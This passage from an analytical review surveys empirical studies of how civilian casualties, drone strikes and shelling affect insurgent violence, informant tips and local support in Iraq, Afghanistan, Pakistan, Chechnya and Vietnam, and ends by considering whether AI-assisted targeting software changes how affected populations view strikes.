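The types of attack give some support to the idea that information was the reason. After Coalition killings, insurgents carried out more shootings and planted more roadside bombs, both of which a neighbour could easily report. They didn't fire more rockets and mortars, which they could launch from a distance with less risk of being seen.

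The fourth step is that losing tips makes the force itself less accurate. *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties* (Foreign Affairs, 2017), an article about the tips study, argues that changes in information affect how well a force can target insurgents. This is a sensible inference but not a measurement. Condra and Shapiro came closer with a rough test of whether units that dealt more with local people killed fewer civilians per insurgent attack. They used small reconstruction projects as a sign of such dealings and found no connection. A unit can pay for a well without talking much to local people, so the test can't settle the question, but it doesn't support the fourth step.

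### Attitudes in Afghanistan

Asking people in a war zone which side they support is dangerous for them and unlikely to produce honest answers. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) therefore used an indirect survey in 204 villages in the mainly Pashtun provinces where the Taliban were strongest. In this kind of survey, some people give their opinion of a policy, and others do so after hearing that a particular group supports it. The difference between the two sets of answers shows what people think of the group, without anyone having to state their view of it directly.

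In a survey, people harmed by the international force supported it less and the Taliban more. But people harmed by the Taliban didn't support the international force any more than before. A foreign army therefore can't count on its enemy's brutality to win people over. The survey relied on people's own reports of harm. The harm also wasn't random, so some of the people harmed may have lived in villages that already disliked the foreigners.

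Wright, Condra and colleagues found in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, using declassified military records, that Afghans did respond to insurgent abuse by giving information to the security forces. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true because people can inform on one side without accepting the other. A farmer might report the insurgents who beat his son and still want the foreigners to leave. The first two steps of the argument are therefore less closely connected than they seem.

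The Afghan reaction to civilian deaths was also slower than the Iraqi one. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) found no effect at first when international forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, but more insurgent violence over a period of six weeks to six months afterwards. They found no such delayed reaction in Iraq. They think the main cause of the Afghan reaction was recruitment, because recruiting and training a fighter takes time, whereas people can stop sharing information quickly. Shapiro, quoted by RFE/RL, said that avoiding two incidents in an average Afghan district meant one fewer attack over the next six weeks. In Helmand province, avoiding ten meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

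### Evidence that strikes reduce violence

Drone strikes in north-west Pakistan appear to have reduced militant violence, at least briefly. Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, examined strikes and militant attacks from 2007 to 2011. Strikes were associated with fewer attacks, fewer deaths in those attacks and fewer killings of tribal elders, whom militants often suspected of helping the government. Violence also fell slightly in neighbouring areas, so the militants hadn't simply moved there.

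Johnston and Sarbahi caution that they had no basis for concluding that the effect outlasted the week of the strike, and that they couldn't tell from their data whether strikes helped the militants recruit. Militants hiding from drones will carry out fewer attacks that week, even if the strike has angered many people.

*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* gives a reason to expect a longer effect. It attributes much of the fall in violence under the drone programme to fear rather than to the damage done by the strikes. Insurgents who thought a drone might be watching travelled less, used their phones less and trusted one another less. This effect doesn't depend on what the population thinks, and it is probably the best argument that a force with good surveillance can manage without local support.

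There is also evidence against the claim that drone strikes create new militants. In a study reviewed by Butt (2019), Aqil Shah interviewed people in Pakistan and found no evidence that strikes had a significant effect on recruitment, locally or nationally. Interviews can miss effects, and people may not admit to sympathising with militants, but the claim that strikes increase recruitment has often relied on anecdotes.

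Killing leaders may still backfire for other reasons. A study by Rigterink, described in Political Science Now's *drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*, examined 137 strikes aimed at an individual leader. Whether a missile hit or missed was essentially luck, so Rigterink could compare what the groups did after each outcome. They carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, ranging from 48 to 70 per cent in those months. The most likely explanation is that new leaders struggled to control their men, so the result provides little evidence about public anger.

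Chechnya is the hardest case for the argument about local support. Russian soldiers there, some of them drunk, shelled villages at random intervals, without careful intelligence or skilled targeting. Dell and Querubin report that a 2009 study by Jason Lyall compared shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled, and found that insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell substantially.

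### Why the results differ

| Study | Use of force | What the researchers measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell and Querubin | Bombing near hamlets in Vietnam | Insurgent activity and local government | Up to about three years | More insurgents, weaker government |
| Shaver and Shapiro | Coalition harm to civilians in Iraq | Tips to the Coalition | The next week | Fewer tips |
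| Condra and Shapiro | Coalition killings of civilians in Iraq | Insurgent attacks | Mainly the next week | More attacks |
| Condra and colleagues | Killings of civilians in Afghanistan | Insurgent attacks | Six weeks to six months | More attacks |
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Drone strikes in Pakistan | Militant attacks | The same week | Fewer attacks |
| Rigterink, in Political Science Now | Drone hits on leaders, compared with misses | Militant attacks | Six months | More attacks |

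Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure effects over different periods. A strike can keep militants in hiding for a week and still bring them recruits months later. The two Pakistani results in the table fit this pattern, although Rigterink's explanation concerns discipline rather than recruitment.

Another difference is that the studies from Iraq and Afghanistan isolate civilian deaths, while those from Pakistan count strikes, many of which killed only militants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that killing a militant prevents two attacks and killing a civilian causes one. A strike that kills three militants and one civilian then prevents a net five attacks, while one that kills a militant and four civilians causes a net two. On those figures, a careful force and a careless one could get opposite results from the same weapon, and both sets of findings would be right.

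A fall in attacks is poor evidence that local people accept the force. In Chechnya, attacks may have fallen because villagers were too frightened to help the insurgents, or because they had left. A force that only wants a quiet month may not care why attacks fell, but one that wants people to pay taxes, serve on the village committee and report bombs has to. In Vietnam, bombing made tax collection less likely and left more committee posts empty.

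Forces also vary in how much they need local people. A patrol in a Baghdad street depended on residents to tell it who had planted a bomb. Johnston and Sarbahi note that drone strikes on particular people in Pakistan reportedly relied on large networks of informers. Those informers may have worked for money or out of hatred for the militants, without accepting American strikes. Paid informers may help only as long as the money and protection last.

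The finding about thin intelligence is probably the most relevant to targeting software. Dell and Querubin expect their results to apply when a force speeds up its air war without increasing its intelligence to match. Software that lets the same staff approve many more strikes could create that situation. The software could also help prevent it if the staff used the time saved to learn who lives in each building.

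### Does it matter that a machine chose the target?

None of these studies can show whether people resent a strike more because a computer picked the target. The hamlet scores were part of a classified process, so Vietnamese villagers were reacting to the bombs and not to the program. People living under strikes today are more likely to have heard that AI is involved, whether or not it was used in the strike that hit them.

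Surveys on the subject have mostly covered people who live outside the areas where force is used. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in early 2021, about three in five respondents opposed autonomous weapons, most commonly because they thought machines should not be allowed to kill. The poll did not include Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan or Yemen. The question also concerned weapons that act without human intervention, so the answers don't measure opinion of software whose proposals an officer approves.

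Michael Horowitz's 2016 survey experiment found that Americans were less opposed to using autonomous weapons if doing so would protect American troops. This helps predict what voters in the attacking country will tolerate, but it is of little use for judging local legitimacy, because villagers have no reason to value the safety of foreign soldiers above that of their neighbours.

There seems to be no published survey on whether a machine's involvement changes how people living under strikes view them. Some might find it worse to lose a relative because of a machine's calculation, especially if no officer will come to explain or apologise. Others might care only that the relative is dead, or might even prefer a machine to soldiers they believe hate them.

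Researchers could test whether using software to choose targets affects local support by adapting the methods they used in Afghanistan. They could describe the same mistaken strike to everyone in a sample of affected villages, but tell a random half that software had proposed the target. They could then ask everyone whether the force had a right to act and whether people should report a hidden bomb to the force. Another version could vary whether people are told that an officer came afterwards to admit the mistake, since that may matter more to a family than how the force chose the target.
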